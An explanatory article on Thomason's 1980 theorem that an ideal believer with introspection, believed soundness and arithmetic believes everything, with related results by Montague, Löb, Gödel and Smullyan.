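# Thomason's paradox of ideal belief and believing one's own consistency

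## Belief as a predicate of sentences

Thomason's paradox is a theorem of philosophical logic about agents that have beliefs about their own beliefs. In 1980, the logician Richmond Thomason published a proof that an agent believes every sentence, including "0 = 1", if it meets four conditions. It believes whatever follows from its beliefs; it believes a small part of arithmetic; whenever it believes a sentence, it believes that it does; and it believes, of each sentence, that if it believes the sentence, the sentence is true. These conditions sound harmless, and much of what they require sounds like good reasoning.

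The proof is short, but it depends on a decision about grammar that most work on the logic of belief makes the other way.

### Two ways to write a belief

The sentence "Mary believes that it is raining" can be divided in two ways. Dividing it after "that" leaves "Mary believes that" and the complete sentence "it is raining". "Mary believes that" is then a belief operator, which attaches to a sentence to make a longer sentence, as the negation sign does. Dividing it before "that" leaves "Mary believes" and the noun phrase "that it is raining", which names the thing Mary believes. "Mary believes" is then a belief predicate, which is true of some things and false of others, as "is prime" is true of 7 and false of 8. Halbach and Rossi (2024), in *Syntax, Truth, Paradox*, divide "It is necessary that water is H2O" in the same two ways. Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge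 and belief, mostly uses operators. The usual notation is a letter B with a subscript for the agent, written in front of a formula (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Logic*, 2019).

Thomason's theorem is about the predicate, and in his setting the things named are sentences. Why would anybody want to write belief that way?

Belief is treated as a predicate of sentences mainly for the sake of generality. Nicolai and Stern, in *A Guide to the Unified Approach to Truth, Modality, and Paradox*, use the example "Everything Mary believes is true". With predicates, this becomes "for every x, if B(x) then True(x)", where x stands where a name could stand. If B is an operator, the formula is ungrammatical, because an operator must be followed by a sentence and a variable for objects is not a sentence ("it is not the case that seven" fails for the same reason). Logicians nearly always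 treat truth as a predicate and belief as an operator, so they have no single quantifier that covers both halves of the example. The computer scientist Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, wants a belief predicate so that a sensible reasoner can record that some belief of its own is false, which is also a claim about some x.

Those who treat belief as an operator can reply by adding a new kind of quantifier that ranges over sentence positions, so that the example becomes "for every p, if Mary believes that p, then p". Nicolai and Stern take this reply seriously and do not think the grammar of English settles the matter. They object that the most developed theories of such quantifiers are usually well behaved only because they rule out self-reference, and that the theories that allow it are still unsatisfactory.

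Treating belief as a predicate also has the advantage of staying inside first-order logic, the ordinary logic of names, predicates, "all" and "some". Perlis gives an example of what can go wrong outside it. Bill and Kathy share a telephone number, 277-1265, and John knows it only as Bill's. Ordinary logic lets one swap two expressions that stand for the same thing. If belief is an operator, swapping "Bill's number" for "Kathy's number" turns "John believes that Bill's number is 277-1265" into "John believes that Kathy's number is 277-1265", which is false. Operator logics need special restrictions to block this step. If belief is a predicate of sentences, the whole quoted sentence "Bill's number is 277-1265" acts as one name, so the expressions inside it can't be swapped.

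Among the disadvantages of treating belief as a predicate, Halbach and Rossi list the loss of the usual possible-worlds semantics and the appearance of paradoxes that one cannot form with an operator. They also note that, given names for sentences, one can rewrite anything written with the operator using the predicate, while the reverse translation needs extra machinery. The predicate language is therefore richer, and the paradoxical sentence is among those that the operator language cannot express without that machinery.

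### Numbers as names

A formal language needs names for its own sentences, and the standard method, which comes from Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness, is to give every sentence a code number. Suppose the symbol 0 gets the number 1 and the symbol = gets the number 2. The formula 0 = 0 is then the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these numbers as exponents on the first three primes gives the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Anyone can recover the formula by factoring 90. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the choice of coding hardly matters as long as there is a mechanical way to convert expressions to numbers and back.

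The language of arithmetic has a term for each number n, which is 0 followed by n successor strokes (0′ for 1, 0′′ for 2). The term for the code number of a sentence φ therefore serves as a name for φ, written ⌜φ⌝. If we add a predicate B to the language, B(⌜φ⌝) expresses that the agent believes φ. We abbreviate this as B(φ). Sentences that contain B also have code numbers, so the language can express beliefs about beliefs, such as B(B(φ)).

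Operations on sentences become operations on numbers. Putting a negation sign in front of a sentence, for instance, corresponds to a computable function that takes the code of φ to the code of ¬φ. How much arithmetic does one need to keep track of such functions? Very little. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, named after Raphael Robinson, has seven axioms:

- 0 is not the successor of any number.
- Different numbers have different successors.
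- Every number except 0 is a successor.
- x + 0 = x
- x + y′ = (x + y)′
- x × 0 = 0
- x × y′ = (x × y) + x

Q lacks the principle of induction, which Peano arithmetic, the standard stronger theory, adds as infinitely many further axioms. Without induction, Q cannot prove even some simple generalizations, such as "x + y = y + x for all x and y", though it proves 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 and every other instance. Coding requires only instances, and Q proves every particular fact about a mechanical operation on sentences once that fact is translated into numbers. Because Q has finitely many axioms, one can join them with "and" into a single sentence. To believe Q, an agent need only believe that sentence and draw consequences from it.

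### A sentence about itself

The diagonal lemma is the step from names of sentences to sentences about themselves. Let A(x) be any formula with one gap, marked by the variable x. Then there is a sentence D for which the equivalence

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝)

is provable in Q. The trick behind it works in English as well. Halbach and Rossi borrow a device from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who built self-reference out of quotation, without any use of "this sentence". A version for belief goes: "yields a sentence Mary does not believe when it follows its own quotation" yields a sentence Mary does not believe when it follows its own quotation. The sentence describes a recipe (take a certain phrase, put its quotation in front of it), and anybody who follows the recipe gets that very sentence back.

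In arithmetic, substituting a number does the work of quotation. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence one gets by taking the formula with code n and writing the term for n in its gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* centers the proof on this operation, which is purely mechanical, so that arithmetic can express it. Now consider the formula

¬B(d(x))

or in words, "the agent does not believe the sentence with code d(x)". It has some code number. Real codes are enormous, so pretend it is 512. Write 512 in the gap, and the result is the sentence ¬B(d(512)). Call it δ. Which sentence has the code d(512)? By definition, the one that results from taking formula number 512 and writing 512 in its gap, and that is δ. So d(512) = ⌜δ⌝. This is a particular fact of computation, hence provable in Q, and with it comes

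δ ↔ ¬B(δ).

(Q has no symbol for the function d, so a full proof uses a formula for the relation "y = d(x)" instead. Nothing else changes.)

The lemma gives a provable equivalence between δ and the sentence that the agent does not believe δ, so the two are either both true or both false. It does not make them the same sentence or give them the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns against relying on the popular reading of δ as "the agent does not believe this sentence". Thomason's argument needs only the equivalence.

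The sentence δ is not paradoxical by itself either. If the agent does not believe δ, then δ is true and the agent has missed a truth. If the agent believes δ, then δ is false and the agent has made a mistake. Both happen all the time. It will matter later that an agent that believes Q, and believes what follows from its beliefs, also believes the true equivalence δ ↔ ¬B(δ), which we write as B(δ ↔ ¬B(δ)).

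Perlis gives a good reason to doubt that the trouble comes from bringing arithmetic into a discussion of belief. The relevant ability is substituting one expression for another in a sentence, which ordinary speakers can do. Someone who complains that an announcement about "Mr. Smith" would have been clearer with "John" in its place has picked out a sentence, altered it, and drawn a conclusion about the altered sentence. A reasoner that could not do this would be missing something elementary about language. Arithmetic is a convenient place to study this ability because its axioms are few and well understood.

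### The ideal believer

The theorem concerns an ideal believer, an agent who believes all logical truths and everything that follows from its beliefs. No person believes every logical truth, but the definition is easier to accept if "believes" is read as "is committed to". Someone who accepts Euclid's axioms is committed to the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, even if they have never thought of the proof. On this reading, B(φ) means that φ follows from the agent's opinions, whether or not the agent has worked that out.

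The standard logic for such an agent grew out of Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) and goes by the name KD45, after the labels of its axioms. It treats belief as an operator. Caie, in *Doxastic Logic*, sets it out as ordinary propositional logic together with the following:

| Label | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | B(φ → ψ) → (B(φ) → B(ψ)) | Deductive closure: if the agent believes φ → ψ and believes φ, it believes ψ. |
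| D | B(φ) → ¬B(¬φ) | Consistency: the agent never believes both a sentence and its negation. |
| 4 | B(φ) → B(B(φ)) | Positive introspection: if the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. |
| 5 | ¬B(φ) → B(¬B(φ)) | Negative introspection: if the agent does not believe φ, it believes that it does not. |
| Rule N | If φ is a theorem, so is B(φ) | The agent believes every theorem of the logic. |

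Caie thinks it is a mistake to ask whether KD45 is *the* correct logic of ideal belief. The axioms describe one idealization, and someone with other purposes can study a different one, for example by dropping negative introspection. That seems right, and it fits Thomason's theorem, which is about what happens when certain idealizations are combined.

Because the axioms are theorems, Rule N implies that the agent believes them. An agent that obeys KD45 therefore has consistent and introspective beliefs, and also believes that it has them. Caie points out that an ideal agent would plausibly believe that it is ideal, but a rational person who falls short of the ideal has no duty to believe that they meet it.

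### Being reliable and believing oneself reliable

The table deliberately omits the principle B(φ) → φ, "if the agent believes φ, then φ is true". The corresponding principle for knowledge, K(φ) → φ, is called factivity, and nobody disputes it, because a person who turns out to be wrong did not know. But even an ideal believer can have false beliefs, since they may reason impeccably from false information.

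Suppose Mary has views about when the last train leaves. "If Mary believes the last train leaves at 11:40, it leaves at 11:40" is a claim about whether Mary is right about the train, and we can test it by checking when the train leaves. "Mary believes that if she believes the last train leaves at 11:40, it leaves at 11:40" is a claim about Mary's confidence in herself, which we can't test that way. Either claim can be true without the other. Mary may trust herself completely but be wrong about the time because she read last year's timetable. She may also remember the time correctly on every occasion and still be too nervous to trust her memory.

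In symbols, the claim about the railway is B(φ) → φ, and the claim about Mary's confidence is B(B(φ) → φ). An agent has believed soundness when the second formula holds for every sentence φ. Perlis explains why it is tempting to grant an agent believed soundness while denying B(φ) → φ. An observer who calls something Mary's belief allows that it may be false, but Mary, in believing it, regards it as true.

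Believed soundness, B(B(φ) → φ), holds for every φ in KD45, although the table does not list it as an axiom. If the agent believes φ, it also believes the weaker sentence "if I believe φ, then φ", which follows from φ. If it does not believe φ, then by negative introspection it believes that it does not, and "if I believe φ, then φ" follows from that, since a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true in this logic. KD45 is also consistent, so when belief is an operator, an agent can have deductive closure, positive introspection and believed soundness together without contradiction.

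The question of what happens with a predicate arose from Richard Montague's 1963 result that a knowledge predicate with factivity and a few companion principles leads to contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) proves this theorem from a diagonal sentence. As *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) recounts, Thomason then obtained a similar impossibility result for idealized belief, although belief had seemed likely to escape the contradiction because it can be false.

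## Thomason's theorem and its proof

Thomason published the theorem in *A note on syntactical treatments of modality* (*Synthese*, 1980). As Perlis restates it, the theorem concerns an agent that meets the following conditions, where φ and ψ are any sentences, including sentences about the agent's own beliefs.

- Positive introspection: B(φ) → B(B(φ)).
- Believed soundness: B(B(φ) → φ).
- Logical truths: the agent believes every sentence that is true by logic alone.
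- Deductive closure: B(φ → ψ) → (B(φ) → B(ψ)).
- Arithmetic: the agent believes Robinson arithmetic, Q.

The list describes an ideal believer that accepts a little arithmetic, notices its own beliefs and trusts them.

According to the theorem, such an agent believes every sentence of its language. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* states the contrapositive, that an ideal believer of this kind with consistent beliefs does not believe Q. This is hard to accept, since none of the axioms of Q is in doubt.

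### The proof

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence δ for which Q proves δ ↔ ¬B(δ). The agent believes everything in the middle column of the table.

| Line | The agent believes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ ↔ ¬B(δ) | This follows from Q. |
| 2 | B(δ) → δ | Believed soundness, for the sentence δ |
| 3 | B(δ) → ¬B(δ) | This follows from lines 1 and 2. |
| 4 | ¬B(δ) | This follows from line 3. |
| 5 | δ | This follows from lines 1 and 4. |
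| 6 | B(δ) | Positive introspection: the agent believes δ, as line 5 shows. |
| 7 | Every sentence | Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. |

Line 4 uses the logical truth that a claim that implies its own negation is false. Line 7 uses the classical principle that everything follows from a contradiction.

Line 6 relies on the fact that the agent now believes δ. By positive introspection, the agent therefore also believes B(δ). This belief does not follow from any of the beliefs above it, whereas on every other line the agent draws a conclusion from things it already believes.

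The proof uses believed soundness and positive introspection only once each, both times for δ. The agent would therefore end up believing everything even if we assumed these conditions only for δ. Exempting δ from them hardly helps, because applying the diagonal lemma to "the agent does not believe x, and 0 = 0" gives a different sentence for which the same proof works, and there are infinitely many more.

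The agent also needs little skill in logic. After line 1 it uses only propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". In *Forever Undecided*, the logician Raymond Smullyan defines a reasoner of type 1 as someone who believes all tautologies (the truths of propositional logic) and whose beliefs are deductively closed. A type 1 reasoner who believes δ ↔ ¬B(δ) and meets the other two conditions for δ can complete the proof. In *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, the computer scientist Bolander (2003) argues from the same sentence and notes that Thomason's original proof was considerably more complicated.

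### A false belief without introspection

If the agent lacks positive introspection, the proof stops at line 5, where the agent believes both δ and ¬B(δ), that is, "δ, but I do not believe δ". Beliefs of this form are known from Moore's paradox. They are odd, but δ and ¬B(δ) do not contradict each other. Given Q, the two are even equivalent, and the agent's beliefs may well be consistent.

But some of these beliefs are false. The agent believes δ, so its belief ¬B(δ) is false. Since δ and ¬B(δ) are either both true or both false, δ is false as well. The agent started in line 2 from B(δ) → δ, the belief that it would not be wrong about δ. That belief, which led the agent to believe δ, is also false, because B(δ) is true and δ is false.

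So a weaker theorem holds without introspection. If an agent believes all logical truths and Q, and has deductive closure and believed soundness, then at least one of its beliefs is false. Equivalently, an ideal believer that accepts Q and makes no mistakes does not have believed soundness. This result still applies if one tries to escape Thomason's theorem by denying that an ideal believer notices all its beliefs.

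Believing something can make it false. Perlis gives the example of an agent with exactly two beliefs. If the agent comes to believe that it has exactly two beliefs, it then has three, and the new one is false. Believing that it has *at least* two beliefs would not cause this problem. The conditional B(δ) → δ is like the "exactly two" belief, in that believing it can make it false. The conditional is true of any agent that does not believe δ, but an agent that reasons ideally, accepts Q and believes the conditional will also believe δ.

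### Montague's theorem and the knower

Thomason's argument builds on two earlier arguments that raise problems for knowledge. Here K(φ) means "the agent knows φ", and κ is a sentence for which Q proves κ ↔ ¬K(κ).

Montague's theorem of 1963 is about theories with three ingredients, which Petzolt (2008), in *A Paradox Remains*, sets out in as many lines: Q, factivity (K(φ) → φ), and a rule that allows one to add K(φ) once one has proved φ. Every such theory is inconsistent. By factivity, K(κ) implies κ, and κ implies ¬K(κ). So K(κ) implies its own negation, and the theory proves ¬K(κ). But ¬K(κ) is equivalent to κ, so the theory proves κ as well. The rule then yields K(κ), which contradicts ¬K(κ). (Montague was thinking of necessity, but the argument is the same.)

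David Kaplan and Montague had found a similar contradiction, now called the knower paradox, in 1960 while working on the puzzle of the surprise hanging. The version in de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*, is the statement "We know that this statement is false". *Three Solutions to the Knower Paradox* lists the principles involved, which include factivity. Two others take the place of Montague's rule. The agent knows that factivity holds, K(K(φ) → φ), and it knows whatever follows from something it knows. The previous paragraph derived κ from K(κ) → κ using only arithmetic. The agent knows K(κ) → κ, so it also knows κ, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

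Montague's rule also yields K(K(φ) → φ), and more quickly. Factivity, K(φ) → φ, is an axiom of his theory, so the rule applies to it. Most philosophers have concluded that one of the three principles behind the knower paradox must be given up. Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, keeps all three and attributes the paradox to classical logic.

According to *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar*, both results generalize a theorem of Alfred Tarski's about truth. Suppose a predicate T satisfies T(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ, as a truth predicate should. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence λ equivalent to ¬T(λ). Since λ is also equivalent to T(λ), this is a contradiction. For knowledge, only the direction T(φ) → φ holds, because many truths are unknown. Montague's rule and the principles of the knower paradox supply just enough of the other direction to derive a contradiction.

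### What collapses

In the theorems about knowledge, the theory about the agent is itself inconsistent, so no agent can satisfy Montague's axioms.

Thomason's conditions, by contrast, are true of some agents. An agent that believes every sentence meets all of them. For example, whenever it believes φ, it also believes B(φ), because B(φ) is itself a sentence. The theory that consists of Thomason's conditions is therefore consistent, even though this agent's beliefs are inconsistent.

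So Thomason's theorem rules out ideal believers of this kind only if we add the premise that an ideal believer does not believe contradictions. Few people would object to that premise. Bolander adds it to the theory as an axiom, ¬(B(φ) ∧ B(¬φ)), which makes the theory itself inconsistent, as Montague's is.

Bolander also lays out the proofs in a way that shows how they are related. He proves Montague's theorem from the principles that the knower paradox uses, together with knowledge of Q, and the proof contains one piece of reasoning twice. The first copy is about the agent and ends with ¬K(κ). The second has the same steps with K in front of each, so it ends with the agent *knowing* ¬K(κ). It soon follows that the agent knows κ, which contradicts the conclusion of the first copy.

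With belief, nothing shows that the agent does not believe δ, because belief is not factive. The proof shows only that the agent *believes* ¬B(δ). Since the agent does in fact believe δ, this is a mistake but not yet a contradiction. Positive introspection produces the contradiction by adding B(δ) to the agent's beliefs, alongside ¬B(δ). Thomason could therefore drop factivity altogether. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) sums up the result by calling mere belief in soundness "already deadly", at least when belief is a predicate.

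The theorem also implies that KD45, the standard logic of ideal belief, becomes inconsistent when one rewrites its axioms with a predicate and adds arithmetic. Positive and negative introspection together yield believed soundness, so the agent believes everything, which axiom D forbids. Bolander proves the inconsistency separately and points out that the axioms don't state any connection between what the agent believes and what is true. That connection comes from negative introspection. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) uses Löb's theorem, a result about provability, to show that KD45 is inconsistent for agents capable of self-referential reasoning.

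### Consistent believers who lack one condition

We can test whether the theorem needs a given condition by dropping that condition and looking for an agent that meets the rest and has consistent beliefs. A set of sentences is consistent if there is a reading of the symbols, even an unintended one, on which all of them are true. Below, the arithmetical symbols keep their usual meaning and only the reading of B varies.

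**Without positive introspection.** Suppose the agent believes Q, every sentence of the form B(φ) → φ, and everything that follows from these. It then meets every condition except perhaps introspection. If we interpret B as a predicate that is true of nothing, each conditional B(φ) → φ is true because its antecedent is false, and Q is still true. The agent's beliefs are therefore consistent. This interpretation misdescribes the agent, but consistency requires only that some interpretation make all its beliefs true. The same interpretation makes every sentence of the form B(φ) false, so the agent believes no such sentence. Introspection therefore fails for all its beliefs. For example, it believes that 0 = 0 but does not believe that it believes this.

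**Without deductive closure.** This agent never combines its beliefs to infer new ones. It believes all theorems of Q, including all logical truths, and all sentences of the form B(φ) → φ. It also believes B(φ) whenever it believes φ, and it has no other beliefs.

This time we read B correctly, as true of exactly the sentences on the list. Then everything on the list is true. The theorems of Q are true, and so is each B(φ) that we added because φ was on the list. A sentence B(φ) → φ could be false only if φ were on the list and false. But φ is shorter than B(φ) → φ, so for any false sentence on the list there would also be a shorter false one, and sentences can't keep getting shorter forever.

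The agent's beliefs are therefore all true, and hence consistent. They include δ ↔ ¬B(δ) and B(δ) → δ, from which δ follows. But δ is not on the list, because if it were, it would be true, and then the agent would not believe it. The agent has the premises and does not put them together. (*A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* announces a similar impossibility result without closure, though with a notice of technical mistakes in some of its lemmas and one theorem. Given the agent just described, such a result must put something else in closure's place.)

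**Without belief in all logical truths.** This agent has a shorter list, which begins with only the conjunction of the axioms of Q and all sentences B(φ) → φ. As before, B(φ) is on the list whenever φ is. The agent has deductive closure because the only conditionals it believes are of the form B(φ) → φ, and it believes B(φ) only when it already believes φ. Its beliefs are all true, for the same reason as before.

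**Without self-reference.** The proof uses arithmetic only to obtain the belief δ ↔ ¬B(δ). If belief is an operator, the diagonal lemma doesn't supply such a sentence, and an agent that believes exactly the truths meets all the conditions, including the one on arithmetic. For this agent B(φ) is equivalent to φ, so we can check the conditions by erasing every B. Positive introspection and believed soundness both become φ → φ, and deductive closure becomes (φ → ψ) → (φ → ψ). If belief is a predicate, no agent can believe exactly the truths, by Tarski's theorem.

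An operator avoids the knower paradox only if the language has no other source of self-reference. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) uses no arithmetic and instead assumes the paradox's problematic sentence as an axiom about a sentence letter p, which is enough to bring the paradox back.

One can also keep the predicate and restrict the sentences to which the conditions apply. In 1988 Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved that the conditions on belief, together with an axiom against contradictory beliefs, are consistent with arithmetic if φ and ψ range only over "regular" sentences. In a regular sentence, B applies only to names of particular regular sentences, never to a variable. The sentence δ is not regular, because without a symbol for the function d one can only write it with a variable ("for every x, if x = d(512), then the agent does not believe x"). Bolander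 gives a second proof in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*. Its main idea is that tracing a regular sentence back to the sentences it is about, and those to the sentences they are about, always ends.

The restriction to regular sentences gives up the generality that made the predicate attractive because, as Bolander says in his thesis, every regular sentence has a counterpart in operator logic. For example, "everything Mary believes is true" is not regular.

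His thesis also has an example that shows how easily self-reference can arise by accident. A robot that stacks colored blocks has no information about a striped block. Its designer records this as something the robot knows, namely that for every x, if x is about the striped block, then the robot does not know x. But this sentence is itself about the striped block. By factivity it is true, so the robot does not know it, and the knowledge base is inconsistent. If we replace knowledge with belief, factivity no longer holds, but a robot with deductive closure and positive introspection will believe both that it believes the sentence and that it does not.

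**Without believed soundness.** The first stage contains Q and everything that follows from it. Each later stage adds B(φ) for every sentence φ obtained so far, along with everything that then follows. The stages continue without end, and the agent believes every sentence that appears at some stage. The agent has deductive closure because any two premises appear together at some stage, which also contains their consequences. It has positive introspection because B(φ) appears at most one stage after φ.

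If B is interpreted as true of exactly the sentences this agent believes, then all its beliefs are true. Q is true, each added B(φ) is true because the agent believes φ, and whatever follows from truths is true. So B(φ) → φ is true of this agent for every sentence φ. Yet the agent does not believe B(δ) → δ, because any agent that reasons as it does and believes that conditional has a false belief. If we add the conditional and the consequences to the agent's beliefs, the agent believes δ. This makes δ false, so the conditional, which was true before we added it, is now false too.

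Factivity holds for this agent, but the agent does not believe that it holds. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* recommends making the same distinction for knowledge, between K(φ) → φ and K(K(φ) → φ). In most of its examples, the paradox disappears if one keeps the first and stops assuming the second. It describes a mathematician who sees that whatever she knows is true but rejects the claim that she *knows* this, because she doubts it can be proved mathematically. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* shows that weakening the assumption that the knower knows its own truthfulness restores consistency in the propositional version of the knower paradox.

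Everything the agent of the stages believes is also true if we read B as true of every sentence. The axioms of Q do not mention B, and each added B(φ) is true on this reading. But ¬B(0 = 1) is false on it, so it does not follow from anything the agent believes. The agent's beliefs are all true, and therefore consistent, but it does not believe that they are consistent.

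## Löb's theorem, Gödel's second theorem and belief in one's own consistency

Thomason's theorem concerns an agent that trusts itself about every sentence of its language. An agent that believes itself consistent believes something much weaker, ¬B(⊥), which says that it does not believe the contradiction ⊥, here 0 = 1. For anyone who accepts that 0 ≠ 1, ¬B(⊥) is equivalent to B(⊥) → ⊥. Such an agent therefore trusts itself about just one sentence, ⊥, which it already rejects.

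In 1931 Gödel proved that a consistent mathematical theory containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Whether an ideal believer can believe in its own consistency depends on how much it knows about its own reasoning.

### Theories that prove things about their own proofs

A proof in a formal theory T is a finite list of sentences, so it can have a code number, as a sentence can. Let Prov(φ) be the arithmetical sentence that some number codes a proof of φ from the axioms of T. Then ¬Prov(⊥) expresses that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if T is consistent, contains Peano arithmetic and has axioms that a machine could list, then T does not prove ¬Prov(⊥).

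Gödel called his 1931 paper "Part I" because he planned a second part with a proof of the second incompleteness theorem, but it never appeared, according to *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021). Later logicians found three properties of Prov that are enough for a short proof. They are called the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions, after David Hilbert, Paul Bernays and Martin Löb. According to *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019), the result that they suffice is essentially due to Löb. To get the version for believers, we replace "T proves" with "the agent believes" and Prov with B.

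| Condition | For a theory T | For a believer |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ). | If the agent believes φ, then it believes B(φ). |
| D2 | T proves Prov(φ → ψ) → (Prov(φ) → Prov(ψ)). | The agent believes B(φ → ψ) → (B(φ) → B(ψ)). |
| D3 | T proves Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)). | The agent believes B(φ) → B(B(φ)). |

For a believer, D1 is positive introspection. Under D2, the agent *believes* that its beliefs are deductively closed, and under D3, it *believes* that it has positive introspection.

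*A Mechanised Proof* points out that D3 does not follow from D1, though the two look alike. If T proves φ, then some particular number codes the proof, and T can confirm this by a computation, which gives D1. For D3, T has to prove that the computation would succeed for every number that codes a proof of φ. Peano arithmetic can prove this using induction. Similarly, a person might notice each of their beliefs without believing that they notice them all.

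According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether T proves the sentence h, given by the diagonal lemma, for which T proves h ↔ Prov(h). It seems that h could be either true and provable or false and unprovable. Löb showed in 1955 that T does prove h, and his argument established a more general result, now called Löb's theorem: if T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ. So T proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it proves φ itself, which makes the conditional trivial.

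### Reasoners who know how they reason

Smullyan carried these results over to believers in *Logicians who reason about themselves*, a conference paper of 1986, and a year later in *Forever Undecided*. The notation hardly had to change, because Gödel had already used B for "provable" (in German, *beweisbar*). Smullyan ranks reasoners by how much they know about themselves:

- A type 1 reasoner believes all tautologies and has deductive closure.
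- A type 2 reasoner also believes that its beliefs are deductively closed (D2).
- A type 3 reasoner also has positive introspection (D1).
- A type 4 reasoner also believes that it has positive introspection (D3).

There is no type 5 because a type 4 reasoner already believes that it meets each of the conditions that define type 4. Since it also knows propositional logic, it can prove about itself anything that we can prove by propositional logic about all type 4 reasoners.

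These reasoners still need a self-referring sentence. Smullyan gets one from an island where knights make only true statements and knaves only false ones. A native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If k is the sentence "this native is a knight", a visitor who accepts the island's rules believes k ↔ ¬B(k), so k serves as the diagonal sentence δ. The visitor can avoid believing this equivalence by doubting the rules, but an agent that believes Q can't avoid believing one like it, because the diagonal lemma supplies the sentence. From here on, all reasoners believe Q.

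### Löb's theorem for a believer

Smullyan gives the example of a type 4 reasoner who has rheumatism and has heard of a cure on the island. His doctor, whom he trusts, tells him that the cure is largely psychological and will work if he believes it will. But he has no evidence that it will work or that he will ever believe it will, so the advice seems useless. Then a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." This remark and his trust in the doctor are enough to lead him to believe that the cure will work.

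Let φ be the sentence "the cure will work". The doctor's statement is B(φ) → φ. The native's remark gives the reasoner a sentence γ that he believes to be equivalent to B(γ) → φ. An agent that believes Q does not need such a remark, because the diagonal lemma provides a suitable γ for every φ.

| Line | The agent believes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B(φ) → φ | Assumption |
| 2 | γ ↔ (B(γ) → φ) | This follows from Q. |
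| 3 | B(γ → (B(γ) → φ)) | Positive introspection, for one half of line 2 |
| 4 | B(γ) → B(B(γ) → φ) | The agent believes that its beliefs are closed (D2). |
| 5 | B(γ) → (B(B(γ)) → B(φ)) | D2 again |
| 6 | B(γ) → B(B(γ)) | The agent believes that it has positive introspection (D3). |
| 7 | B(γ) → B(φ) | This follows from lines 5 and 6. |
| 8 | B(γ) → φ | This follows from lines 1 and 7. |
| 9 | γ | This follows from lines 2 and 8. |
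| 10 | B(γ) | Positive introspection: the agent believes γ, as line 9 shows. |
| 11 | φ | This follows from lines 8 and 10. |

In lines 3 to 7 the agent works out what would happen if it believed γ. It would also believe B(γ) → φ, notice that it believed γ, and so conclude φ. These lines hold whether or not the agent believes γ. The argument uses the agent's trust in itself only at line 8.

The theorem implies only that the reasoner believes the cure will work. If the doctor was right, this belief makes the cure work. If not, the reasoner may well have arrived at a false belief by reasoning validly from the doctor's claim about the power of belief.

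The doctor's remark is unusual, but ordinary confidence has the same form. Suppose Mary is a type 4 reasoner without an opinion on whether the last train leaves at 11:40. She thinks that she is reliable about trains, so she believes "if I believe it leaves at 11:40, it does" and also "if I believe it does not leave at 11:40, it does not". By Löb's theorem, the first of these beliefs commits her to thinking that the train leaves at 11:40 and the second to thinking that it doesn't. So a type 4 reasoner can't even regard itself as reliable about a timetable, unless it already has an opinion on what the timetable says. (If it has one, it can't be equally open to trusting the opposite opinion without rejecting that it would ever hold it, and that belief leads to trouble as well, as we will see.)

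### Believing oneself consistent

If φ is ⊥, line 1 of the proof is B(⊥) → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬B(⊥), and line 11 is ⊥. Hence a type 4 reasoner that believes itself consistent is inconsistent. This is Smullyan's version of Gödel's second theorem. Since Peano arithmetic satisfies D1, D2 and D3, the same proof with Prov in place of B proves the original theorem.

A more direct argument for this case adapts one that the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives for theories. It uses the sentence δ from Thomason's proof. A type 4 reasoner can think: "If I believed δ, I would also believe ¬B(δ), which follows from it. But I would notice that I believed δ, so I would believe B(δ) too, and I would be inconsistent." The reasoner therefore believes B(δ) → B(⊥). If it also believes ¬B(⊥), it concludes ¬B(δ). The rest of the argument is the same as Thomason's.

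The two proofs differ only in how the agent reaches ¬B(δ). Thomason's agent derives it from the belief that B(δ) → δ, that is, that δ is true if the agent believes it, and needs no beliefs about how it reasons. Gödel's argument replaces this with the much weaker belief ¬B(⊥), but the agent must know that its beliefs are closed and introspective.

Smullyan also has a result that lies between these. He calls a reasoner "peculiar" if it believes some sentence and also believes that it does not believe that sentence. Thinking that one is never peculiar is hardly conceited, and Smullyan doubts that a person could be peculiar. Yet a type 3 reasoner that believes it will never be peculiar becomes inconsistent. In each row of the following table, an ideal believer with positive introspection believes Q, and its beliefs are inconsistent.

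| What the agent believes about its reasoning | What it believes about its reliability |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | If it believes δ, then δ is true. |
| Its beliefs are deductively closed. | It never believes a sentence while believing that it does not believe it. |
| Its beliefs are deductively closed, and it has positive introspection. | It is consistent. |

The more the agent knows about how it reasons, the less confidence it takes to ruin it.

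The last row implies that dropping negative introspection, the axiom that people find least plausible, does not save the predicate version of KD45 from inconsistency. An agent that obeys the remaining axioms also believes them, so it is a type 4 reasoner that believes itself consistent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* derives the contradiction in this way, without using negative introspection, under the name "Consistency Disaster".

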